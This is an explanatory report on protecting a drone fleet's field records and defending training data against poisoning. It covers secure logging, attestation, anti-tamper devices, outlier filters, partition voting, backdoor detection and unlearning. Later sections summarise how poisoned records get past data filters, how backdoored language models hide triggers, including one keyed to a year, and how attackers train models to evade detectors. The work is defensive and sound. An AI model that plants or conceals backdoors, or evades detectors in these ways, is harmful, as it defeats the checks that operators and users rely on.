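The maker can check its field records by running controlled trials. It flies the drone past pylons that its engineers have already inspected and compares the error rate with the rate in the archive. A hundred passes would be too few to distinguish a 1 percent error rate from a 2 percent rate, since the expected difference is a single error. With 1,000 passes the expected counts are 10 and 20, a gap that would seldom arise by chance. That many flights take time, staff and a range with damaged equipment on it, and a range covers only some of the weather and terrain in which the fleet operates. The maker therefore has to compare results from similar conditions, because an easy range could make accurate records look false. This check may be impossible for the systems that IDA considers too dangerous to test live and too hard to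 simulate, which are the systems for which IDA would rely most on field records.

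## Protecting records on the unit, in transit and in storage

The survey drone's maker can encrypt records to hide them from most thieves and sign them to detect most later changes. Neither protection works well once an attacker controls the drone, because the drone will then encrypt and sign whatever the attacker wants. A record's safety therefore depends largely on whether the drone made it before or after the attacker took over.

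### Before the first picture

Altered logging software could record false data, so protection must start when the drone switches on. In secure boot, the processor checks the maker's digital signature on each program before running it. The maker creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This stops a thief from installing a modified logging program, but an attacker can still exploit a flaw in a program the maker signed. The Tesla researchers also used a voltage glitch to get past a check of this kind.

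Some drones may lack even this protection. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) examines three Holy Stone models and reports no evidence that the flash memory of one, the HS720, is encrypted or signed.

The drone also needs a secret key to sign its records. If it keeps the key in an ordinary file, anyone who copies the file can forge the drone's records from another computer for as long as the maker accepts that key. A security chip can instead generate the key, keep it inside and give out only signatures. Someone who breaks into the drone's software can still get false records signed, but only while they control the drone. Each drone should have its own key, so the maker can reject records from one drone without cutting off the rest of the fleet.

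### Sealing records against a captor

The simplest way to encrypt the memory card is with one symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts. The drone must keep this key to write its next record, so a captor who extracts it can read everything on the card. If the whole fleet shares the key, one captured drone exposes every drone's records.

Public-key encryption avoids this problem. The collector, which is the maker's server for incoming records, has a public key that only encrypts and a private key that decrypts. Public-key encryption is slow for large files, so the drone combines it with symmetric encryption:

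1. The drone generates a random symmetric key for the new record.
2. It encrypts the record with that key.
3. It encrypts the key with the collector's public key and stores the result beside the record.
4. It erases the symmetric key and the unencrypted record.

A captor then finds encrypted records, encrypted keys and a public key that can decrypt neither. The drone cannot read its own past.

Sealing does not protect records the drone has yet to make, because an attacker who controls the drone can copy each frame before encryption. A captor can also still query the model. Sealing also does not prove where a record came from, since anyone with the public key can encrypt a false one. The private key becomes a valuable target because it opens every intercepted sealed record. The maker can reduce this risk by replacing the key pair every few months and keeping the private key on a machine with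 no internet connection.

### Changing the key after every record

A forward-secure log prevents an attacker from secretly rewriting what the drone recorded before its capture. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee (1997) with first defining this property. The best-known design is in Schneier and Kelsey's conference paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, which they followed with a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

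The design uses a hash function and a message authentication code (MAC). A hash function turns any data into a short number, usually 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it or to find two inputs with the same result. A MAC is a tag that only someone with the secret key can compute.

At the start of a log, the drone picks a random key A₁ and sends it to the collector, encrypted with the collector's public key. The collector confirms receipt, so it knows that a log exists. For each record j, the drone then computes

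Kⱼ = hash("encrypt", type, Aⱼ)

Cⱼ = the record, encrypted with Kⱼ

Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ, type)

Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

Aⱼ₊₁ = hash("next", Aⱼ)

and erases Aⱼ and Kⱼ. The type says what kind of record it is, such as a camera frame or a battery reading. Because each Y depends on the one before, the tag Zⱼ covers every record up to j. The collector knows A₁, so it can compute all the later keys, check the tags and decrypt the records.

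Suppose an enemy captures the drone just after record 500. The drone holds A₅₀₁, but the enemy cannot reverse the hash to get A₅₀₀ or any earlier key.

| What the captor tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read record 300 | Fails, because K₃₀₀ comes from the erased key A₃₀₀ |
| Alter record 300 | The collector finds that the tags no longer match |
| Swap records 300 and 301 | The collector finds that the chain is broken |
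| Replace records 481 to 500 with false ones | The collector rejects them, because the captor lacks A₄₈₁ to A₅₀₀ |
| Delete records 481 to 500 and add nothing | The collector may not notice |
| Write a false record 501 | Succeeds |

Deleting the end of the log is an obvious way to hide a break-in. Under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the drone would end every log with a closing record, which the captor could not forge in position 481. If the closing record is missing, the collector knows that the log ended abnormally, but a crash or a flat battery could also be the cause. Ma and Tsudik point out that the collector also needs to know how many records there should be. This would be easy to calculate if the drone logged exactly one record a second, but most systems log events as they occur.

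Ma and Tsudik solve the problem by combining all the tags into one. In simplified form, the drone computes

Tⱼ = hash(Tⱼ₋₁, MAC(Aⱼ, Cⱼ))

overwrites Tⱼ₋₁ and keeps no individual tags. A captor who wants the log to end at record 480 needs T₄₈₀, which the drone has overwritten and which nobody can recompute without the old keys. The captor can still destroy the whole log. The collector will then know that a log is missing, but it cannot recover the contents.

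A single tag also saves space. Ma and Tsudik calculate that the earlier design adds at least 64 bytes to every record, which they consider impractical for small devices such as medical implants. The disadvantage of a single tag is that an auditor who finds a mismatch knows that someone changed the log but not where. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise called Nitro, which occasionally stores an encrypted copy of the current tag. An auditor can use these copies to find the part of the log that is still intact. Because the copies are encrypted, an attacker cannot recover an old tag and pass it off as the latest one.

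These schemes work only if the drone signs a record before the attacker can reach it. Many loggers queue events and process them later, and researchers have shown that an attacker can take over a machine quickly enough to change the queue. Nitro therefore signs each event as it happens and replaces the key immediately. The old key also has to be erased completely. Flash memory often writes a new value in a different place and leaves the old one behind for a while, so the keys should stay in working memory or a security chip.

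In Schneier and Kelsey's design, a technician who reads the log directly from the drone checks the chain of hashes and asks the collector to check only the last tag. An attacker who took over at record 500 can alter earlier records that the drone has not uploaded, recompute the chain and put a valid tag on record 600. The collector will discover this when it later checks every tag, but by then the technician may have acted on false information. To prevent this, Ma and Tsudik add a second combined tag that the technician can check without the collector's help.

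The collector could forge records too, since it knows A₁. This matters if investigators suspect the drone's maker of falsifying records after an accident. Ma and Tsudik also offer a version that uses digital signatures, so outsiders can check the log without being able to forge it.

### Valid signatures on false records

A valid signature shows which unit's key signed a record, but not that the sensor recorded something real or that the unit was uncompromised. The drone will correctly sign its picture of a staged scene. Screening has to determine whether such a record would harm the next model.

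Signatures also cannot show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a secure log for AI agents that use software tools. According to the paper, the log protects the events it receives but cannot detect an action that bypassed it.

The maker may also not know when a unit was compromised. Schneier and Kelsey warn that an attacker could leave the old records alone, continue the log normally and record a fake break-in hours later. If the real break-in came at record 450 and the fake one at record 500, the maker might train on 50 records that the attacker controlled.

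Hardware attestation can reduce this uncertainty. As the drone starts, a security chip stores a hash of each program the processor loads. The collector sends a random number, and the chip signs it with the hashes. The collector then compares the hashes with those of approved software. An attacker cannot reuse an old signed response, because the random number changes every time.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary secure log to an aircraft crew's logbook, and attestation to a flight recorder sealed by its manufacturer. Investigators trust the flight recorder because the crew neither built it nor controls who opens it. The comparison slightly overstates the protection, because attestation at start-up only shows which software the drone loaded, and an attacker may exploit a flaw in that software later. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions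 for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) adds that attackers may bypass secure boot or compromise the systems that check the attestations.

Some small devices can also report the path that execution took through their programs, which may reveal an attack that occurs after start-up. However, *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) points out that a compromised device can withhold this report. The missing report indicates that something is wrong but not how the attacker got in. The paper proposes giving the device's trusted hardware its own communication interface, so that the compromised software cannot block the report.

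### Anti-tamper devices

A captor can take the drone to a laboratory and work on it for months. Anti-tamper devices are meant to prevent this by erasing the keys when they detect an opened case, a cut wire or an abnormal voltage. Porter and colleagues say in the IDA report that AI systems need such devices.

They also warn that an enemy could use the anti-tamper devices to destroy or disable the systems they protect. If heat or a false radio signal triggered the erasure, an enemy could disable drones in flight without capturing any. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to attack the devices and check that they work in realistic conditions, including enemy interference.

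An accidental trigger, perhaps from a hard landing, does less damage if the drone seals its records with the collector's public key, because the collector still has the private key and can read the memory card if someone recovers it. If the drone used a single symmetric key with no copy elsewhere, the same accident would make the records permanently unreadable.

The log and the anti-tamper sensors can support each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggest recording every attempt to breach a device's protection. A successful attacker will want to delete that record, but the forward-secure log will reveal the deletion when the device next contacts the collector.

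### Sending records over an unreliable link

Before an upload, the drone and the collector should authenticate each other by each signing a random number sent by the other. This stops a fake server from collecting records and an unauthorized computer from submitting them. It does not stop a hijacked drone that still has its key from submitting records. The two sides then agree on a temporary encryption key and erase it after the upload, so that someone who later steals their permanent keys cannot decrypt a recording of the session.

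An attacker might also record a genuine upload and send it again, which would give those records extra weight in training. To prevent this, the drone includes a unique batch number in the data it signs, and the collector accepts each number only once.

Batch numbers also help when the drone spends hours out of range. The drone queues its batches and deletes each one only after the collector returns a signed receipt. If the receipt for batch 17 gets lost, the drone sends the batch again. The collector recognises the number, checks that the hash matches, discards the copy and sends another receipt. If the contents differ, either the software has a fault or someone else is using the drone's key. Batches may arrive out of order, so the collector lists the missing numbers and does not treat a flight as complete until those batches arrive. It orders events by batch number because an isolated drone's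 clock may drift.

A long outage can still cause losses, because the drone has to discard records if its memory card fills up. An enemy could cause this deliberately by jamming the link. The drone can at least keep the hashes of the discarded records, which take little space and show what is missing.

How often a drone should upload depends on how likely it is to be captured. If it uploads every hour, a captor can destroy at most an hour of records. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that when two devices meet, each should log the other's latest chain value. If someone later rewrote one drone's history, it would no longer match the value in the other drone's log. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version for devices without any connection, in which couriers carry the messages on disks.

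Encryption does not hide the size of an upload, so the drone can add meaningless data until every upload reaches a standard size. Padding 412 megabytes to 500, for example, means sending 21 percent more data. If the drone also uploads on a fixed schedule, an observer learns little about how busy it has been. But the observer can still detect the radio signal and perhaps locate the drone.

Some records must also stay secret for longer than today's encryption may remain secure. An enemy can store encrypted uploads now and decrypt them years later if a powerful enough quantum computer becomes available. Such a computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the most widely used public-key methods. The danger is greatest for systems such as military aircraft, which may serve for decades. A later software update can protect new uploads, but not those the enemy has already stored.

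In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements that should resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. They use more space, with a typical ML-DSA signature taking 3,309 bytes compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. At ten records a second, signing every record would add about 119 megabytes an hour instead of 2.3. The drone can avoid most of this increase by signing once per batch and using MACs for individual records, since quantum computers pose much less of a threat to MACs and hashes.

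Records can enter the maker's archive through a one-way gateway. A light source on one side sends data along a fibre to a detector on the other, and the gateway has no hardware for sending anything back. An intruder who reaches the archive's network cannot use this connection to copy the records out. If the private key is also kept behind the gateway, a break-in at the internet-facing server exposes only sealed records. The gateway does not block false records.

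Without a return path, the archive also can't confirm that it has received a record. The server in front of it therefore has to send each record more than once or add error-correcting data, and it has to keep its own copy until staff have compared the record counts on both sides. New models must leave the archive's network by another route, which needs its own controls.

### Detecting changes in the archive

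A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one record without downloading the archive. With four records, the archive hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, and then computes

h₁₂ = hash(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = hash(h₃, h₄)

root = hash(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that it holds record 3, the archive supplies the record along with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the root with a trusted copy. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so an archive of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

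*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) extended this idea to archives that keep growing. Its version can also prove that a new root covers all the records under an older root, unchanged and in the same order. If someone relabels a cracked insulator between Monday and Friday, the archive cannot produce hashes that match both days' roots. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a simple chain of hashes. They stress that tampering goes unnoticed unless someone audits the log by requesting these proofs.

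The auditor's copy of the root must be out of the intruder's reach. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a log for robots, warns that an attacker who can replace the log and every outside checkpoint can calculate a new, consistent history. A dishonest operator could also show different histories to different people. *NovaFabric* (2026) guards against this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint. The drone maker's customers could act as witnesses without seeing one another's records, since a root reveals nothing useful about the records themselves.

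Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish their roots on a public blockchain, for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust. They estimate that this would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events if the system publishes a root after every 100. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, so the real cost could differ. An intruder may be able to rewrite up to 100 events before the system publishes the next root.

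The researchers tested each layer by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed only the changes to the last event, because there was no later event to check it against. Adding a Merkle tree revealed all the edits and deletions. Only the published roots exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log.

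None of these methods can verify that a record was accurate when it entered the archive. If a contractor mislabels a picture, the tree will preserve the wrong label. Reviewers can trace the mistake more easily if the archive keeps the original record and adds each correction as a new one, with the name of the person who made the correction.

### Limiting who can read, write and delete

Most people who work with the archive need only some of the records and only one kind of access. The software that admits new records needs to add them but doesn't need to read old ones. Trainers need to read records but not change them, and should not see the test set. Labellers need to see the pictures assigned to them and add labels. Storage administrators can move encrypted files without having the keys.

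Cryptography can enforce part of this division. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each record's encryption key depends on the record's type, so the collector can give a technician the keys to battery readings but not to camera frames. The technician cannot use those keys to alter anything, because they do not reveal the keys that authenticate the records. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, an auditor investigating three events receives only the keys to those three. However, anyone who obtains the main key for a batch can derive the keys to every event in it.

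People with separate roles can still misuse the access they have. The archive can require a second person's approval for the most dangerous actions, such as exporting many records or changing test labels, so that an attacker needs two accounts. The maker can also split the collector's private key so that any two of three employees can reconstruct it, much as Schneier and Kelsey propose splitting a log's starting key among several machines. Two-person approval works best for rare actions, since people who receive dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

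Deleting old records limits what a thief can take, but the maker needs records for regression tests and accident investigations. It could, for instance, keep ordinary camera frames for 90 days and frames from accidents or the hard-case collection for longer. Crosby and Wallach describe how an append-only archive can delete expired records and prove that it deleted no others.

Another way to delete a record is to destroy its encryption key and leave the unreadable contents in place. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that deleting a single event's key is not enough in their system, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again. The maker would have to re-encrypt anything it wanted to keep and then destroy the batch key. It would also have to find any unencrypted copies, such as pictures on a labeller's computer.

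### What secure logging costs

Recent measurements suggest that hashing and signing add little overhead on a device that makes only a few records a second. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) tests a Merkle tree for small connected devices, though on a workstation with artificial records.

| Source | What the researchers tested | Result |
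|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Nitro on a 36-core server under heavy load | Lost 0 to 2.2% of log data, compared with 31 to 98% for an older secure logger |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Full secure log for AI agents, artificial workload | 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20.3 and 272 for plain logging |
| Yağız and colleagues | Merkle tree with 100,000 records | Over 130,000 records a second, using less than 5 megabytes of memory |

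*Agent Flight Recorder* reports in its abstract that the system adds about 48 microseconds per event, but that figure is the total, including plain logging. The system adds about 27 microseconds over plain logging, and added about 14 in a check on 38 events from real coding agents.

At 48 microseconds per record, the survey drone would need 1.7 seconds of computing time to process the 36,000 records it produces in an hour. Even a processor 100 times slower would use only about 5 percent of its time. The extra 240 bytes per record would add less than 9 megabytes an hour. These figures are too low for records that contain camera frames, because the drone has to hash and encrypt the whole picture.

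Proofs can also take more space than their hashes alone. In a log of 10,000 records, Yağız and colleagues needed 14 hashes per proof, or 448 bytes, but the proofs averaged 1,006 bytes in the format they used. At that ratio, the 640-byte proof for a million records might take about 1,400 bytes in practice.

Secure logging is harder on servers that produce thousands of events a second. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the older secure logger, QuickLog2, used 16 to 895 percent as much processor time as the programs it monitored, and it lost more than 90 percent of the log data in six of the seven stress tests. An attacker could flood such a server with harmless activity so that the logger drops the records of the break-in before signing them.

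## Screening records before training and recovering from poisoning

Signatures and hash trees let through harmful records that are authentic, such as a recording of a staged scene, a customer's dishonest rating or a contractor's wrong label. The maker therefore also has to screen the contents of its records and plan for the harmful ones it misses.

### Deciding which records to admit

Provenance checks come first because they take little computation. Admission software can reject a record whose signature fails verification, and hold back records from a drone that its owner has reported stolen or that started up with unapproved software.

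A contribution cap limits how many records any one drone or customer can add to a training set. Suppose 1,000 drones each send 5,000 frames, and the maker trains on at most 100 from each. A hijacked drone then supplies at most 100 of the 100,000 training records, or 0.1 percent, and an attacker who wants to place 250 needs three drones. Caps work less well for user accounts because accounts are easier to get than drones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, point out that an attack on data collection could be as easy as creating a new account. Applying the cap to something that costs money to duplicate, such as a paid subscription, makes this harder. Caps also discard legitimate data. If only one drone works in the mountains, it may hold most of the fleet's pictures of ice, and the maker would still train on at most 100 of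 its frames.

The maker can also compare records from different units. Photos of the same pylon taken by two drones in the same week should look roughly the same, and a technician can check any that don't. This may expose a hijacked drone that alters its frames, but not a staged scene, because both drones would photograph the same fake insulator. The check also works only where two drones have flown, and a mismatch may just mean that an insulator cracked between the flights. Cars suit this check better, since many of them pass the same junction every hour.

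Human reviewers can notice oddities that no program measures, but they cannot look at everything. Reviewing 100,000 pictures at half a minute each would take 833 hours. A random sample of 1,000 would take about eight hours and would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of 250 false records. The reviewer might still miss it, because a correctly labelled pylon with an orange ribbon on it looks harmless.

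### Why outlier filters miss coordinated records

Software can check every record and discard the ones that differ most from the rest, which works well on simple data. In the earlier example of cable joints that average 40°C, ten false readings of 540°C raised the average of 1,000 readings to 45°C. If a filter discards everything outside 30 to 50°C, ten false readings can raise the average to 40.1°C at most.

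Filters are weaker when each record contains many measurements. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements, and honest records typically vary by about 1 unit in each. An honest record then lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the average record. A filter that checks only this total distance will accept a false record that matches the average in 9,999 measurements and differs by 100 units, or 100 times the typical variation, in the one the attacker wants to distort.

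Koh and colleagues tested five filters. Two measured a record's distance from the average of its class, either overall or along the line between the two class averages. The other three flagged records poorly fitted by a model trained on all the data, records that broke the usual correlations between measurements, and records far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

An attacker can easily fool the nearest-neighbour filter with six identical false records. Each has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six pass however far they are from the honest data. To get past the class-average filters, the researchers treated the filters' limits as constraints and searched for the most damaging records that satisfied them. In one version of the attack, they chose a model that made many errors on real cases but fitted its training data well, then looked for records that would make training produce that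 model. The resulting model fits these records well, so the defender can't find them by looking for records that it fits badly.

The researchers added false records equal to 3 percent of the honest ones. This raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 percent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 percent. The outlier filters stopped all the older attacks, which were designed without considering such defenses, so outlier removal is still worth having against careless attackers.

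Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers and assumed an attacker who knew the honest training data, the test data and the training method. Real attackers would usually know less. But the weakness probably extends beyond linear models, since the Phantom Transfer attack on language models worked despite 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data.

### Letting many models vote

Partition voting limits the influence of each false record without trying to identify it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training records into k parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote on every new input. Each record goes into only one part, so an inserted false record can affect only one vote.

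Each record's contents determine which part it goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k. If they assigned records in order of arrival instead, one inserted record could move every later record into a different part and change every model.

Suppose 600 models vote "cracked" and 300 vote "undamaged". In the worst case, each false record switches one vote from "cracked" to "undamaged", which narrows the gap by two. After 149 false records the vote is 451 to 449. After 150 it is a tie, which a fixed rule decides. In general, with n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer cannot change as long as the number of inserted records is less than

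(n₁ − n₂) / 2

Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it removes an honest record from one part and may put a false one in another. The same vote therefore withstands only about 75 altered records.

The guarantee holds whatever the false records look like, so making them look typical does not help the attacker. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also applies to inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on honest data.

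The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions after which the vote would still be correct for at least half of the test pictures.

| Data set | Models | Records per model | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
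|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models strengthened the guarantee on the digits with a small loss of accuracy, but reduced both the guarantee and the accuracy on the harder tasks, because weak models disagree with one another, which shrinks the winning margin. A single ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 can exceed 90 percent accuracy. Tolerating nine changes in 50,000 records is also limited protection when a few hundred false records can plant a backdoor, though nine is a guaranteed minimum and a real attack might need many more.

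Better designs may not improve much on partition voting. If a model needs at least n records to learn a task, an archive of N records can train at most N/n competent voters, so the vote can withstand at most about N/(2n) false records. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

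The guarantee is much stronger if the maker trusts its pictures and doubts only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures and use only its own share of the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89 percent accuracy and a median guarantee against 392 changed labels. This method would protect the drone's maker from a dishonest labelling contractor but not from staged scenes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate the worst that false labels could do to such a vote.

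Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied partition voting to a language model that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a model with about 1 billion parameters and retrained each copy on its own 100 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote pick a different tool. The vote picked the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before this training. The guarantee covers only changes to the 50,000 examples, so if the original model had a backdoor, all 500 copies could inherit it.

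Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. A company could run them in parallel on many processors, but a drone that classifies ten frames a second would have to run a model 5,000 times a second. The guarantee also weakens over longer answers. In another test, with 20 models and a single changed record, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer on average.

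Voting seems to work better in practice than the guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted 10 percent of a preference dataset to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9 percent of the time against a single model and 5.7 percent of the time against a vote among 20 models. Voting reduced the success rate in all 24 comparisons.

### Testing the finished model for a backdoor

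A maker that trains a single model can still test it for a backdoor before release, most simply by trying many possible triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports such a test on six adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. Researchers trained each adapter with between 0 and 50 poisoned examples, then put various prefixes before prompts and counted how often each prefix produced the attacker's behaviour.

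With 0 or 5 poisoned examples, no prefix succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. The best prefix succeeded 28 percent of the time with 15 examples, 53 percent with 20, and always with 25 or more. The researchers had included the real trigger in their list, which a maker could do only by luck. But the strongest backdoors also responded to several other prefixes, so a maker might detect them without guessing the exact trigger. Some triggers are not phrases. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that behave well in standard safety tests and turn harmful when the prompt mentions a particular year.

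The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on the problem in its TrojAI programme. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two main ways to search for a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models, since the oddities become too faint to find in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that would activate a backdoor, such as a small patch that makes the model call almost any insulator undamaged. It needs much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

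Trigger inversion can also find "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model has learned from unpoisoned data. For example, a model may associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows include it. Finding one does not prove that anyone attacked the model, but an attacker could still exploit it. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

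One way to narrow the search is to let the model write freely in case it repeats poisoned text it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the franchise.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

Other detectors check each input while the model is running. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, prompt a text classifier to explain each answer briefly. If the explanation has unusually little in common with the input, a hidden trigger may have determined the answer. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 5 percent of clean inputs. Across two models, five data sets and four kinds of attack, their detector did better than every other detector they tested.

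Even this false-alarm rate may be too high for a busy system. At 5 percent, a drone that classifies 36,000 pictures an hour would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. If one picture in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be only three or four genuine cases in that hour. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also aimed for 5 percent and measured 5.2 to 7.6 percent on models without a backdoor.

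Attackers who know how a detector works can try to train the model to evade it. Recent studies disagree on how well this succeeds:

- *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that compares a language model's output with the predictions of a small "draft" model. Hiding the difference mostly weakened the backdoor too. In one setting the backdoor remained fully effective, and the detector still ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one about 92 percent of the time.
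- In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the strongest attack suppressed the sign that the detector relied on, but the backdoor disappeared with it.
- In *Assimilation Matters* (2025), researchers trained 75 models that combine pictures and text to evade their detector in each setting. The backdoors kept working, and in the setting they highlight the detector found 97.5 percent of them.
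- Liu and Zou also tested attacks that manipulate the model's explanations as well as its answers. A second round of checks, such as whether the quoted evidence supports the answer on its own, made these attacks easier to detect but did not close the gap.

Liu and Zou's result is probably the most relevant to a fleet. In the first two studies, the attacker changes the training objective, which someone who can only add records to an archive cannot do. Such a person could, however, add records with false answers and plausible explanations.

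A detector can also look strong because nobody has yet designed an attack against it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect results, including on a model trained to evade detectors that read its internal activations. But the paper's method does not rely on those activations, so the test does not show how well the method would work against an attack designed for it.

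The drone's maker can also compare the new version with the previous one. If the two classify 150 of 10,000 stored pictures differently, a technician can review those 150 in 75 minutes. Many differences involving one make of insulator would be a reason to examine the recent records of that make. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor if both versions have it or if no stored picture contains its trigger.

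### Finding the false records

Once the maker discovers an attack, it has to work out which records to remove. If it knows that someone hijacked a particular drone, it can use provenance data to find the records that came from that drone. If it knows only that the model makes a strange error, it can use influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a given answer. *Delta-Influence* (2024) applies them to poisoned data.

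Finding most of the false records may not be enough. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, researchers manipulated 1 percent of the training data, and retraining without 80 percent of the manipulated records still left harmful effects. In an archive of 100,000 records, that would mean finding 800 false records and missing 200. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the missed records put the trigger back into the retrained model.

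The maker should therefore remove every record from a suspect source, including those that look normal. Because each drone is capped at 100 records, removing one drone's records loses little data. Removing everything is harder when the suspect is a contractor who labelled a third of the archive, but the maker can then keep the pictures and pay someone else to relabel them.

### Trying to make a model forget

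Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove the effect of chosen records from a trained model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an older language model. Even when given the complete list of false records and up to 10 percent of the original training compute, no method removed the effects of every attack.

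One attack was meant to make the image classifier less accurate on all pictures. With 1,250 false pictures among 50,000, its accuracy fell to 69.6 percent. Further training on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent from retraining without the false pictures. The same method typically failed to remove errors aimed at particular pictures. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the false records, reduced the classifier to guessing in this test.

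Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that false records move the weights further than clean records do, and in directions that clean records do not affect. In the earlier linear model, for example, clean records never affect the weight on the trigger, so further training on them leaves the backdoor unchanged, even if the model's other answers improve.

Later studies claim more success. *BackFlush* (2026) adds data to a model and then removes that data's effect, which also removes existing backdoors. One version reportedly keeps the model as useful as before, while another makes it worse. *DUP* (2025) detects likely poisoned samples and then trains the model to forget them, and its designers say this also works against attackers who adapt. Both results concern backdoors in language models and come from the methods' own designers, so they do not overturn Pawelczyk's broader finding.

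*MUBox* (2025) compared many unlearning methods and found that their results varied greatly with the type of attack and the setting, even when the defender had identified the false records. One method preserved accuracy with 2,500 false records but not with 5,000. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues still described complete removal as unsolved.

Unlearning sometimes helps when the maker knows only a few of the false records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that selective synaptic dampening removed a simple backdoor when researchers had identified only a tenth of the manipulated data. This method weakens the weights that matter most to the known false records. It can also damage the model, though Schoepf and Foster's version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. Attackers may also prepare for unlearning. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024),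 Marchant and colleagues designed false records that push an unlearning method past its permitted error, which forces the defender to retrain.

### Why rollback needs old data as well as old models

Suppose the maker released version 5 in January, version 6 in March and version 7 in May, and later learns that false records began arriving in February. It can quickly put version 5 back on the drones, but this also brings back faults that later versions fixed. Rollback leaves the false records in the archive, so engineers will use them again if they train version 8 on everything in it.

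The maker therefore needs a version history of its data. For each model, it should keep a list of the exact records and labels used in training, along with the training code, its settings and the starting weights. The list can consist of hashes, which take up only 3.2 megabytes for 100,000 records. Engineers can then confirm that version 5 used none of the suspect records, and rebuild version 7 without them to see whether the strange error disappears.

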